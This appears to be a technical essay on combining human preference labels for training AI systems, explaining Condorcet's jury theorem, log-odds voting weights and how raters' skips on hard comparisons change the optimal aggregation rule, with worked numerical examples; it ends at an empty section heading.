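# Weighting human raters who can skip: do Condorcet's optimal weights hold for AI preference labels?

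## What is being combined when several people rate the same AI outputs?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then train them further to make their responses more useful and less harmful. Much of this second stage has relied on people choosing the better of two responses to the same request. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

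When several people judge the same two AI responses, they make mistakes and disagree, so a developer has to combine their judgments into one training signal. The simplest rule is a majority vote. A weighted vote, which gives more reliable people more influence, should do better. Mathematical work that began with the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 shows how much more accurate a group can be than a single judge, and which weights make it most accurate. Whether those results hold for people who label AI responses depends on what developers ask them and what happens to their answers.

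### From the rater's screen to the training run

A comparison is one prompt with two AI responses, A and B. A rater is a person, or sometimes a model, who judges which response is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at NVIDIA collected about 40,000 such comparisons for a public dataset. Each rater reads the conversation and both responses, then picks one of six options, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. A seventh option means that neither response is valid. Raters justify their choice in a sentence or two. They may search the web to check facts but may not use an AI model. Three to five people rate each comparison independently.

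*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank outputs. Second, the designers aggregate the rankings wherever several people judged the same output. Third, they use the result to build a reward model, which assigns a score to any response. Fourth, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring responses. Weighted voting belongs to the second step and affects the finished system through the third and fourth.

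Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If the model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 0.73. The training penalty is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the rater chose A, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty over the dataset. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so nobody has to say how good a response is in absolute terms. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit naturally with probabilistic models of choice.

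Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does without the reward model. It takes pairs of a chosen and a rejected response and trains the language model on them directly. In the notation of Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, the penalty for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, with

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

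Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from that copy. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, $\Delta$ is $\log 4$, about 1.39. The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with a change in probability in place of the score.

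Both methods can lose the size of a majority. Suppose three raters out of five choose A. A reward model fitted to all five labels fits them best when it scores A above the other output by $\log(3/2)$, about 0.41, which predicts that 60% of raters choose A. If the developer first reduces the five labels to "A wins", the penalty keeps falling as the score difference grows, exactly as it would after a unanimous vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) objects to existing training methods because they count a vote of 3 to 2 the same as one of 5 to 0.

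### Answers, ties, skips and comparisons never shown

Suppose the record for a comparison shows two votes for A, one for B and two blanks. The blanks could have come about in several ways, and the reasons for trusting the 2-to-1 count depend on which one occurred. The two remaining raters may have judged the responses equally good. That is a tie, and it is evidence that A and B are close. They may instead have seen the comparison and declined to judge it. That is a skip, and whether it is evidence of anything depends on why they declined. Or they may have been unassigned, meaning nobody showed them the comparison. If the assignment was random, these blanks carry no information.

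Published datasets seldom distinguish these events. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyses MultiPref, in which each of 10,461 comparisons has four labels, two from crowd workers and two from screened experts, on a five-point scale that allows ties. Because every comparison has all four labels, the data would not show whether a rater had declined one along the way. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for training reward models, used a slightly smaller version in which 26.32% of all labels were ties. It excluded ties from both training and evaluation, and drew one of the four labels on each comparison at random to imitate how developers typically collect preference data.

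When only one person rates each comparison, there are no votes to weight. PRISM, a public dataset, assigns one participant to each conversation, as Jha notes, so no two people rate the same item. Errors can then cancel only across different comparisons, when the reward model is trained on them, and a weight can only make one rater's labels count for more in that training.

Raters for the NVIDIA dataset cannot choose a tie, but combining their labels can produce one. Wang and colleagues keep the three labels on each comparison that agree best, average them on a scale from −3 to +3 and round to the nearest whole number. If two raters find B slightly better (+1 each) and one finds A slightly better (−1), the average is one third, which rounds to 0. This turns a two-to-one majority into a tie that no rater reported, and Wang and colleagues leave such comparisons out of reward-model training.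 The rules also require some skips. For example, raters must flag and skip tasks that call for coding ability unless they belong to the coding group, as well as tasks that need fluency in a language their group doesn't cover. A single rater can also remove a whole comparison, however the others voted, by choosing "Neither response is valid".

In a small audit described in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option combines two of the events, because it covers a rater who has firmly concluded that both responses are wrong and also one who has no idea. Statistical methods often carry over this kind of ambiguity from the data. Huang and colleagues code a tie as 0 and include only the raters who labelled each comparison, so a rater who declined and one who was never asked are both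 left out.

### Human labels beside AI labels in 2026

Language models can now do a version of human raters' work for much less money. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human-labelled comparison at about 1.30 dollars, against one to two cents for a synthetic one, in which one model writes the conversation and another picks the better response. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data. Human labels never produced better results at equal cost. With 13,000 dollars of human labels, two of the three models surpassed the best synthetic result on general helpfulness, but none caught up on summarization. A language model judged the results, which somewhat weakens the comparison, although on small samples it agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

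Some developers no longer collect new preference labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without a reward model, because a program can check the answer to every training prompt. For open-ended requests, no program can verify the answer, so somebody must still have supplied preferences at some point.

The largest companies still use people, though outsiders cannot tell how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom are at Anthropic, write in *Who's in Charge?* that training now often includes synthetic data but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from the company's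 own models and data made by professionals and vendors, but has no separate entry for preference labels.

AI labels also raise the question of how to combine votes. To label one synthetic comparison, Banerjee and colleagues sampled 32 judgments from a single model, shuffled the order of the responses each time and took the majority. On helpfulness, an average of 91.9% of the votes matched the majority. This agreement is less impressive than it would be among 32 people. It mostly shows that the model is consistent, since all the samples share any blind spot the model has.

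### Accuracy, independence and Condorcet's theorem

Accuracy here means the probability that a rater's answer is correct, given that the rater answered. A rater who sees 100 comparisons, skips 20 and gets 60 of the remaining 80 right has an accuracy of 0.75, not 0.60. This definition assumes that each comparison has a correct answer, which is doubtful for some requests.

Raters are conditionally independent if, once the correct answer is known, one rater's response doesn't help predict another's. Two such raters with accuracy 0.7 are both right on 49% of comparisons, both wrong on 9%, and split on the remaining 42%. They agree on 58%, more than the 50% expected from random guessing, because each tends to choose the correct answer, so agreement alone doesn't show that raters are dependent. They are dependent if they are both wrong on more than 9% of comparisons, for instance because a confident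 tone misleads them both.

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns an odd number $n$ of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each votes, each is right with the same probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises with every pair of added voters and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, $P_n$ falls towards 0, and a single voter is more likely to be right than any larger group.

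| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 94% | 98% |

The gain from adding raters comes entirely from close votes. Suppose two raters join a group of three, and all five have accuracy 0.7. The new raters can change the outcome only if the first three split 2 to 1, which happens 63% of the time, and both new raters vote against the majority. In a 2 to 1 split, the majority is right with probability 0.7. The new raters therefore correct a wrong majority with probability 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.147, and overturn a right one with probability 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.063. The difference, 0.084, multiplied by 0.63, gives 0.053, which is the increase in majority accuracy from 78% to 84%.

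A developer who records only the winner loses information about how likely it is to be correct. By the same arithmetic, if A and B are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the majority has a 70% chance of being right after a 3 to 2 vote among these raters, the same as a single rater, and a 98.6% chance after a 5 to 0 vote.

Later work drops the requirement that all voters be equally accurate, and gives each vote a weight of $\log(p/(1-p))$ for a rater of accuracy $p$. Human preference labels may still break four assumptions:

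- Independence. Raters can share habits as well as opinions. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read, people often decided before finishing the responses, and the words they passed over clustered near the end. Two raters who both stop early will both miss an error in the last paragraph.
- Full participation. Condorcet's voters all vote. Raters skip, sometimes because the rules require it and perhaps also because an item is hard.
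- One accuracy per rater. A single number has to describe the same person on French poetry and on database code. NVIDIA's use of separate groups for science, programming and languages suggests that its researchers did not expect it to.
- A correct answer. The two experts on a MultiPref comparison disagree with each other 50.1% of the time, according to Jha. Some of that is surely error. Some of it may be two competent people who want different things from a response, and then the word "accuracy" has nothing to refer to.

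## What weights are best when raters err independently, and do skips change them?

Suppose that every comparison between A and B has a correct answer, that each rater has a single known accuracy, and that raters err independently. The best rule then gives each vote a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. Skips don't change these weights and get zero weight themselves, provided each rater is as likely to skip when A is better as when B is.

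### From Bayes' rule to a weighted vote

Before anyone votes, let A and B be equally likely to be the better response. Rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whichever response is better. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the votes, and let $A$ inside a probability stand for "A is the better response". Bayes' rule gives the odds on A once the votes are in:

$$\frac{P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(B \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid A)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid B)}.$$

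The prior odds $P(A)/P(B)$ equal 1, so they drop out. Because the raters err independently, the remaining fraction splits into one factor per rater:

$$\frac{P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(B \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid A)}{P(x_i \mid B)}.$$

If rater $i$ votes for A, the factor is $p_i/(1-p_i)$, since the vote is correct if A is better and a mistake if B is. If rater $i$ votes for B, the factor is $(1-p_i)/p_i$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

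$$\log\frac{P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(B \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \sum_{i \text{ votes A}} w_i \;-\; \sum_{i \text{ votes B}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

When the sum is positive, A is more likely than B to be the better response, so choosing A is less likely to be wrong. If a rule makes the choice that is less likely to be wrong for every pattern of votes, no rule using the same votes, with or without weights, can have a lower overall error rate.

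| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

A rater who guesses at random gets zero weight. A rater who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. One rater of accuracy 0.9 outweighs five raters of accuracy 0.6 who all vote the other way, but not six.

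Economists usually credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Lloyd Shapley had proved it independently in 1979, and his proof appears in Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). Shapley then learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics. Engineers who combine signals from several sensors call it the Chair-Varshney rule.

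If one response is more likely to be better before anyone votes, the log prior odds stay in the sum. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) gives this general form. Suppose A always comes from a newer model whose responses are better 80% of the time. The sum then starts at $\log 4$, or 1.39, in favour of A, the same as adding a vote for A from a rater with accuracy 0.8. Random ordering removes this advantage if "A" means only the response shown first. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which combines answers from several language models, shuffles the options for this reason and assumes that the order doesn't affect the models' judgments.

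If the sum equals $L$, the probability that A is better is $\sigma(L)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function that turns score differences into predictions in a Bradley-Terry reward model. Ai and colleagues present this as a theoretical justification for the Bradley-Terry model. That seems too strong to me, because $\sigma(L)$ is the probability that A really is better, whereas the reward model uses the same formula to predict how often a rater will choose A.

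### Five raters, two of them good

Shapley and Grofman consider a panel of five raters with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the two best raters, deciding alone, is right with probability 0.900. A simple majority of all five is right with probability 0.877. The log-odds weights are 2.20 for each of the two best raters and 0.41 for each of the others. With these weights, the panel is right with probability 0.927.

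With these weights, the two best raters decide whenever they agree, because their combined weight of 4.39 exceeds the others' 1.22. They are both right 81% of the time. They disagree 18% of the time, and their votes then cancel, so the other three decide by majority and are right with probability 0.648. The weighted vote is therefore right with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648, or 0.927.

Simple majority gives a different result from the optimal weights only when the two best raters agree and the other three all oppose them. The probability that it overturns a correct judgment this way is 0.81 × 0.4³, or 0.052, and the probability that it corrects a wrong one is 0.01 × 0.6³, or 0.002. The difference between these probabilities is the entire loss of five percentage points.

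Many other weights produce the same decisions. Shapley and Grofman list (1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9), (0.47, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.15), the last of which gives the two best raters quite different weights although they are equally accurate. Five raters can vote in only 32 ways, and the weights affect only which side wins in each case. Here, weights produce the same decisions if the two best raters together outweigh the other three, and if either of them, joined by any two of the others, outweighs the remaining two. A developer who estimated the accuracy of both at 0.65, or at 0.99, would therefore make the same decisions as one who knew that it was 0.9. But the probabilities attached to those decisions would be wrong, which matters if training uses them.

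For small panels, the best rule is often to follow one rater or take a simple majority. With accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third rater's weight of 0.85 exceeds the other two's combined 0.61, so the best rule is to follow the third rater. This gives an accuracy of 0.70, against 0.673 for a simple majority. If the first rater's accuracy rises to 0.65, no rater's weight exceeds the other two combined, and a simple majority becomes the best rule, with an accuracy of 0.719. Ai and colleagues prove that, in general, the weighted vote is strictly better than every single rater unless one rater's weight is at least the sum of all the others'.

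Simple majority is also the best rule for five raters whenever the two heaviest weights add up to less than the other three. This is true of any five raters with accuracies between 0.65 and 0.70. A developer who only wants to pick the winner therefore gains nothing from weighting three or five similar raters when all of them answer. With four raters, weights can still help by breaking a 2 to 2 tie.

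### How much error remains

Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, asked how often the best rule still goes wrong. Their answer depends on a quantity they call the committee potential:

$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i - \tfrac12\right)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Its meaning comes from the margin of the vote. Rater $i$ adds $w_i$ to the correct side with probability $p_i$ and takes $w_i$ away with probability $1-p_i$. On average, therefore, the correct side leads by $2\Phi$. Berend and Kontorovich show that the standard deviation of this lead is at most $2\sqrt{\Phi}$, so a large potential means that the lead is large compared with its fluctuations. They prove that

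$$\frac{3}{4\left[1+\exp(2\Phi+4\sqrt{\Phi})\right]} \;\le\; P(\text{error}) \;\le\; \exp(-\Phi/2).$$

The error is small if and only if the potential is large, but the bounds that the potential gives for a panel of five are too loose to be of much use. The panel above has a potential of 1.88, which puts its error between 0.00007 and 0.39, while its true error is 0.073. Kontorovich and Avital's later bounds narrow the range to 0.034 to 0.169.

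The potential is more useful for comparing raters. A rater of accuracy 0.9 contributes 0.88 and one of accuracy 0.6 contributes 0.04, a ratio of about 22, although their weights differ only by a factor of 5.4. The weights compare single votes, so six raters of accuracy 0.6 outweigh one of accuracy 0.9 only if all six agree, which seldom happens. A majority vote needs about 40 raters of accuracy 0.6 to be right as often as one rater of accuracy 0.9. At an accuracy of 0.51 the contribution falls to 0.0004, so a developer gains very little from adding raters who barely beat chance.

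### Why a skip usually counts for nothing

Li, Vempaty and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option*, study crowd workers who may skip a question they cannot answer. In one of their examples, people transcribe Hindi without speaking it. A French speaker might not hear whether a consonant is aspirated, and so skip that question, but can still answer others about the same sound.

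Let $s_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ skips, and let $p_i$ now be the accuracy among the comparisons that the rater answers. Each rater has three possible responses:

| Response of rater $i$ | Probability if A is better | Probability if B is better | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | $(1-s_i)\,p_i$ | $(1-s_i)(1-p_i)$ | $p_i/(1-p_i)$ |
| Votes for B | $(1-s_i)(1-p_i)$ | $(1-s_i)\,p_i$ | $(1-p_i)/p_i$ |
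| Skips | $s_i$ | $s_i$ | 1 |

The factor $1-s_i$ cancels from the ratio for either vote, and a skip has a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero. The weights are therefore the same as before, however often the rater skips, as long as accuracy is measured only on answered comparisons. The rater in the earlier example, who skipped 20 comparisons out of 100 and had an accuracy of 0.75 on the rest, gets a weight of 1.10. Counting the skips as mistakes would cut the weight to 0.41 and give that rater's answers too little influence. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system that labels training data with many imperfect rules instead of people, also bases each rule's weight on its accuracy when it gives a label, and uses a separate term for how often it gives one.

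Suppose that in the panel of five, one of the 0.9 raters votes for A, the other skips, and all three 0.6 raters vote for B. The odds on A are 9 × 1 × (1/1.5)³, or 2.67, so A is better with probability 0.73. A simple majority would choose B by three votes to one.

In this case, the weights that looked interchangeable when everyone voted also give different results. With (1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9), the vote is now a tie, while with (0.26, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16), another set on Shapley and Grofman's list, B wins. Each skip leaves a smaller panel, and weights that suit the full panel may not suit the smaller one. Shapley and Grofman point out that log-odds weights depend only on a rater's own accuracy and stay optimal whoever else is in the group. No other weights have this property, apart from the same weights multiplied by a common factor. Developers whose raters can skip therefore have a practical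 reason to use log-odds weights, even where simpler weights would work for a full panel.

Skips still reduce accuracy because they leave fewer votes. Five raters of accuracy 0.7 reach the right answer 84% of the time if all of them vote, but 76% of the time if each skips 40% of comparisons at random. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) likewise includes the answering rate in its error bounds but not in its weights. The paper assumes that a missing label carries no information, and it uses one set of probabilities both for workers who choose their items and for workers who are assigned them. Under that assumption, a dataset that doesn't distinguish skips from unassigned comparisons loses no useful information.

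### When a skip is evidence

The cancellation requires each rater's probability of skipping to be the same when A is better ($s_A$) as when B is better ($s_B$). If the two differ, a skip adds $\log(s_A/s_B)$ to the sum, and each of that rater's votes contributes an extra $\log\frac{1-s_A}{1-s_B}$.

Take a rater who is right on 80% of answered comparisons, and who skips 30% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is better:

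| Response | Probability if A is better | Probability if B is better | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 0.56 | 0.18 | +1.13 |
| Votes for B | 0.14 | 0.72 | −1.64 |
| Skips | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.10 |

A skip now adds $\log 3$ in favour of A, almost as much as a vote for A does. A vote for B counts for more than a vote for A, even though the rater is equally accurate in both cases, because the rater is more likely to answer when B is better. With only this rater, tossing a coin after each skip would give the right result 74% of the time, and choosing A after each skip would raise that to 79%.

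Such a difference requires some property that distinguishes the responses, such as length. It cannot arise if A and B are only positions on the screen, the developer assigns them at random and the raters ignore position. Suppose A is the longer response. Raters may skip more often when A is better, because its advantage may lie in details they cannot check. When B is better, they may easily see the padding in A. A developer could use these skips as evidence only by recording which response was longer and estimating the skip rate for each case on comparisons with known answers.

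Even a rater who never skips can also need a different weight for each of their two possible votes. In Kontorovich and Avital's general rule, each rater has one accuracy when A is better and another when B is better. A rater who favours long responses might choose the longer one 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. That rater's vote for the longer response has a weight of $\log(0.9/0.4)$, or 0.81, and their vote for the shorter one has a weight of $\log(0.6/0.1)$, or 1.79.

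Rates of skipping must be equal, and each rater's skips must also be independent of the other raters' responses among comparisons with the same correct answer. Hard comparisons can break this independence by making several raters skip and the rest less accurate.

### What skipping is worth under a simple majority

Many developers count votes equally, in which case the result can be more accurate when weak raters skip. If one rater has accuracy 0.8 and two others guess, and all three must answer, the majority is right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If the two guessers skip, the good rater decides alone and the probability rises to 0.80. With log-odds weights, it is 0.80 in either case, because a guess has a weight of zero.

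In the panel of five, the benefit is less regular when the weaker raters do better than chance. The figures below assume a coin toss breaks ties.

| Who skips | Simple majority | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.877 | 0.927 |
| One 0.6 rater | 0.855 | 0.918 |
| Two 0.6 raters | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| All three 0.6 raters | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| One 0.9 rater | 0.756 | 0.900 |

With the best weights, a skip can lower accuracy but never raise it. Similarly, *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) proves that a weighted model of automatic labelling sources has a higher error if the most accurate source abstains. Under a simple majority, a skip can raise or lower accuracy. A skip by one weak rater lowers it because ties become possible, but skips by two weak raters make the simple majority as accurate as the weighted vote.

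In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) studies voters who do a series of practice tasks with feedback, then vote on a final task only if they are confident enough that their accuracy exceeds a chosen level, such as one half. A voter who starts with no opinion and gets three practice tasks right and two wrong is about 65% confident of being better than chance, so they vote if the required confidence is 50% but abstain if it is 75%. Karge proves a version of Condorcet's theorem for the voters who remain.

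These voters decide whether to take part before they see the final task, so their abstentions cannot depend on its answer. When a rater skips after reading two responses, the skip may depend on which response is better. Requiring raters only to be better than chance may also not be enough for a small panel. Raters with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 would all meet that requirement once they knew their own accuracy, yet their majority vote is less accurate than the best rater alone.

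Skipping can reproduce the best weights if people may withhold part of a vote. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, considers online organisations whose members each hold many votes. If every member casts votes in proportion to their own log-odds weight, an ordinary count gives the same result as the optimal rule. For example, if a member with 0.9 accuracy casts all ten of their votes, a member with 0.6 accuracy should cast about 1.8. Members must know their own accuracy and agree on a common scale, which would be hard for paid labellers. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) reaches nearly the same weights by having uninformed voters give their votes to experts in the right proportions, while any uninformed voters left over abstain.

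### When three responses are enough

A rater with an accuracy of 0.8 may be 80% sure of every answer, or sometimes certain and sometimes guessing. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, ask what is lost when votes don't record this difference. In their model, people could report exactly how likely they think option A is to be right, and the best rule multiplies the resulting odds. They prove that a weighted vote between two options, with a suitable threshold for winning, can always match this rule if and only if each person's evidence can produce at most two different odds. If people may also abstain, the limit is three, and abstention gets its own weight, which is zero when the evidence behind it favours neither option.

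Letting raters skip can make the combined label more accurate. Suppose one rater is right with probability 2/3 on every comparison, and another is right with probability 0.8 on half of all comparisons and can only guess on the other half. If both must vote, the second rater's overall accuracy is 0.65, and the best rule is to always follow the first rater, for an accuracy of 0.667. If the second rater skips instead of guessing, the developer can follow the second rater's answer when there is one and the first rater's otherwise, which raises accuracy to 0.733.

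Ben-Yashar and Danziger also give an example in which the option to abstain is not enough to convey a rater's evidence. Each rater sees three independent clues and votes with the majority of them. If each clue is right with probability 2/3, one rater is right 74.1% of the time. Adding a second rater who only votes leaves accuracy at 74.1%, because a coin toss has to settle every disagreement. If both raters report how many clues favoured each side, accuracy rises to 79.0%. Each rater's clues can split four ways, from three for A to three for B, so raters need four possible responses to report the split. A graded scale, such as the six steps from "much better" to "much worse" that NVIDIA's raters use, can carry this information if each step reflects a consistent strength of evidence.

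## What goes wrong when raters skip the hard items?

When several raters skip a comparison because it is hard, their skips are evidence about how much to trust the remaining votes. If all raters are alike and better than chance, the skips change how confident we should be in the majority's choice but not which response to choose. If some raters judge hard items much better than others, the skips can also change which response to choose.

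Li and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all questions are similarly difficult. Ding and Zhou (2016) avoid it in the same way in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, which examines when letting workers answer "unsure" saves a developer money. In their model, a skip is evidence about the worker's ability but not about the item.

### A sum over difficulty levels

Suppose each comparison has a difficulty level $d$ that nobody observes, and let $q_d$ be the share of comparisons at that level. At level $d$, rater $i$ skips with probability $s_{id}$ and otherwise gives the right answer with probability $p_{id}$. Raters respond independently given both the correct answer and the difficulty. Neither the difficulty nor the skip rates depend on whether A or B is better. The probability of a set of responses $x$ when A is better is then

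$$P(x \mid A) = \sum_d q_d \prod_{i \text{ votes A}} (1-s_{id})\,p_{id} \prod_{i \text{ votes B}} (1-s_{id})(1-p_{id}) \prod_{i \text{ skips}} s_{id}.$$

The formula for $P(x \mid B)$ is the same, with $p_{id}$ and $1-p_{id}$ swapped. The skip probabilities canceled from the ratio when there was a single difficulty level, but they no longer do because each level now has its own factor inside the sum. If raters skip hard items more often, every skip increases the hard level's share of both sums.

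Difficulty is an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls a common cause. A common cause can make people's errors correlated even if they never speak to each other.

### Identical raters can still follow the majority

Let all $n$ raters have the same skip rate $s_d$ and the same accuracy $p_d$, with $p_d$ above one half at every level. Suppose $a$ of them vote for A, $b$ vote for B, and $a > b$. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

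$$P(x \mid A) - P(x \mid B) = \sum_d q_d\, s_d^{\,n-a-b}(1-s_d)^{a+b}\,\big[p_d(1-p_d)\big]^b\,\Big[p_d^{\,a-b} - (1-p_d)^{a-b}\Big].$$

The last bracket is positive at every level because $p_d$ is larger than $1-p_d$. No other factor is negative, and at least one term is positive if the raters' responses can occur. So A is more likely to be the better response however many raters skipped, and the best rule is to follow the majority of those who answered.

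The skips still affect how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose half of all comparisons are easy and half are hard. Each of five raters skips 10% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and votes correctly on 95% of the remaining easy items and 55% of the remaining hard ones. If two vote for A and three skip, A is better with probability 0.62. If the developer had shown the comparison only to the two who voted, the probability would be 0.96. Both cases produce the label "A", but a developer who trains on probabilities should treat the label with three skips as only somewhat better than a guess.

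*A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) gives an earlier example without skips, in which all voters share one accuracy, drawn at random for each election. Following the majority is still the best guess, but extra voters hardly help. If the shared accuracy is equally likely to take any value from 0.1 to 1, it averages 0.55, and the majority is right at most 56% of the time, however many people vote.

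These voters are sometimes worse than chance, so the proof above assumes more than is necessary when everyone votes. The assumption matters much more when raters can skip. If the five raters' accuracy on hard items drops from 55% to 40% and nothing else changes, they are still right on 78% of the items they answer. But when two vote for A and three skip, B is now the better response with probability 0.67. The skips show that the item is almost certainly hard, and on hard items these raters tend to choose the wrong response. If the three who skipped had never seen the comparison, A would be better with probability 0.93.

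Raters could plausibly do worse than chance on some items. For example, a fluent answer with a false claim in it could fool most people who don't check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more finely one describes the circumstances of a vote, the more plausible it is that voters err independently within each circumstance, but the more likely it is that some circumstances mislead most of them. A developer who divides hard items into obscure and deceptive ones may get a better model of the raters, but will probably have to give up the assumption that they beat chance at every level.

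### One expert and five novices

Now let the raters differ. An expert works alongside five novices, and easy and hard comparisons are again equally common.

| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Expert's skip rate | 0 | 0 |
| Each novice's accuracy | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Each novice's skip rate | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The expert is right on 87.5% of all comparisons, which gives a log-odds weight of 1.95. A novice answers 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, so their accuracy on answered items is (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55)/1.3, or 0.827, and their weight is 1.56.

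The expert votes for A, two novices vote for B, and three novices skip. With fixed weights, B wins by 3.13 to 1.95, which corresponds to a 0.77 probability that B is better. The full calculation needs four products, one for each combination of difficulty and correct answer. On an easy item, a novice votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and wrongly with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. On a hard item, these probabilities are 0.22 and 0.18.

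| | If A is better | If B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Easy item | 0.95 × 0.045² × 0.1³ = 0.000002 | 0.05 × 0.855² × 0.1³ = 0.000037 |
| Hard item | 0.80 × 0.18² × 0.6³ = 0.005599 | 0.20 × 0.22² × 0.6³ = 0.002091 |
| Sum | 0.005601 | 0.002127 |

Since both levels are equally common, $q_d$ cancels. The probability that A is better is 0.005601/(0.005601 + 0.002127), or 0.72, so A is the best choice.

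The skips reverse the result because they are evidence that the item is hard. A novice is six times as likely to skip a hard item as an easy one, so three skips multiply the odds that the item is hard by 216, raising the probability from 0.48 to 0.995. On an easy item, the expert and a novice deserve the same weight, 2.94, so two novices should outvote one expert. On a hard item, the expert's weight is 1.39 and a novice's is 0.20, so the expert should outvote even all five novices together.

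Adding up every possible pattern of responses gives the accuracy of several rules for this panel. A coin toss breaks ties under simple majority.

| Rule | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the expert | 0.950 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Simple majority | 0.998 | 0.692 | 0.845 |
| Fixed log-odds weights | 0.998 | 0.746 | 0.872 |
| Expert's vote worth 3.5 novice votes | 0.986 | 0.799 | 0.893 |
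| Full calculation | 0.992 | 0.798 | 0.895 |

The log-odds weights do slightly worse than ignoring the novices. They gain about five points on easy items, where the expert was already right 95% of the time, and lose slightly more on hard ones.

Counting the expert's vote as 3.5 novice votes recovers nearly all of the loss, even though it still gives skips no weight, so fixed weights are not the main problem. But 3.5 can't be calculated from the raters' individual accuracies. It depends on how often the novices are wrong together, which also matters when raters share mistakes for reasons other than difficulty. It also suits only a panel in which all five novices have seen the comparison. Suppose the developer shows the comparison to the expert and two novices, and both novices answer and disagree with the expert. The novices' choice is better with probability 0.62, but this weighting would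 follow the expert.

### When difficulty doesn't change the choice

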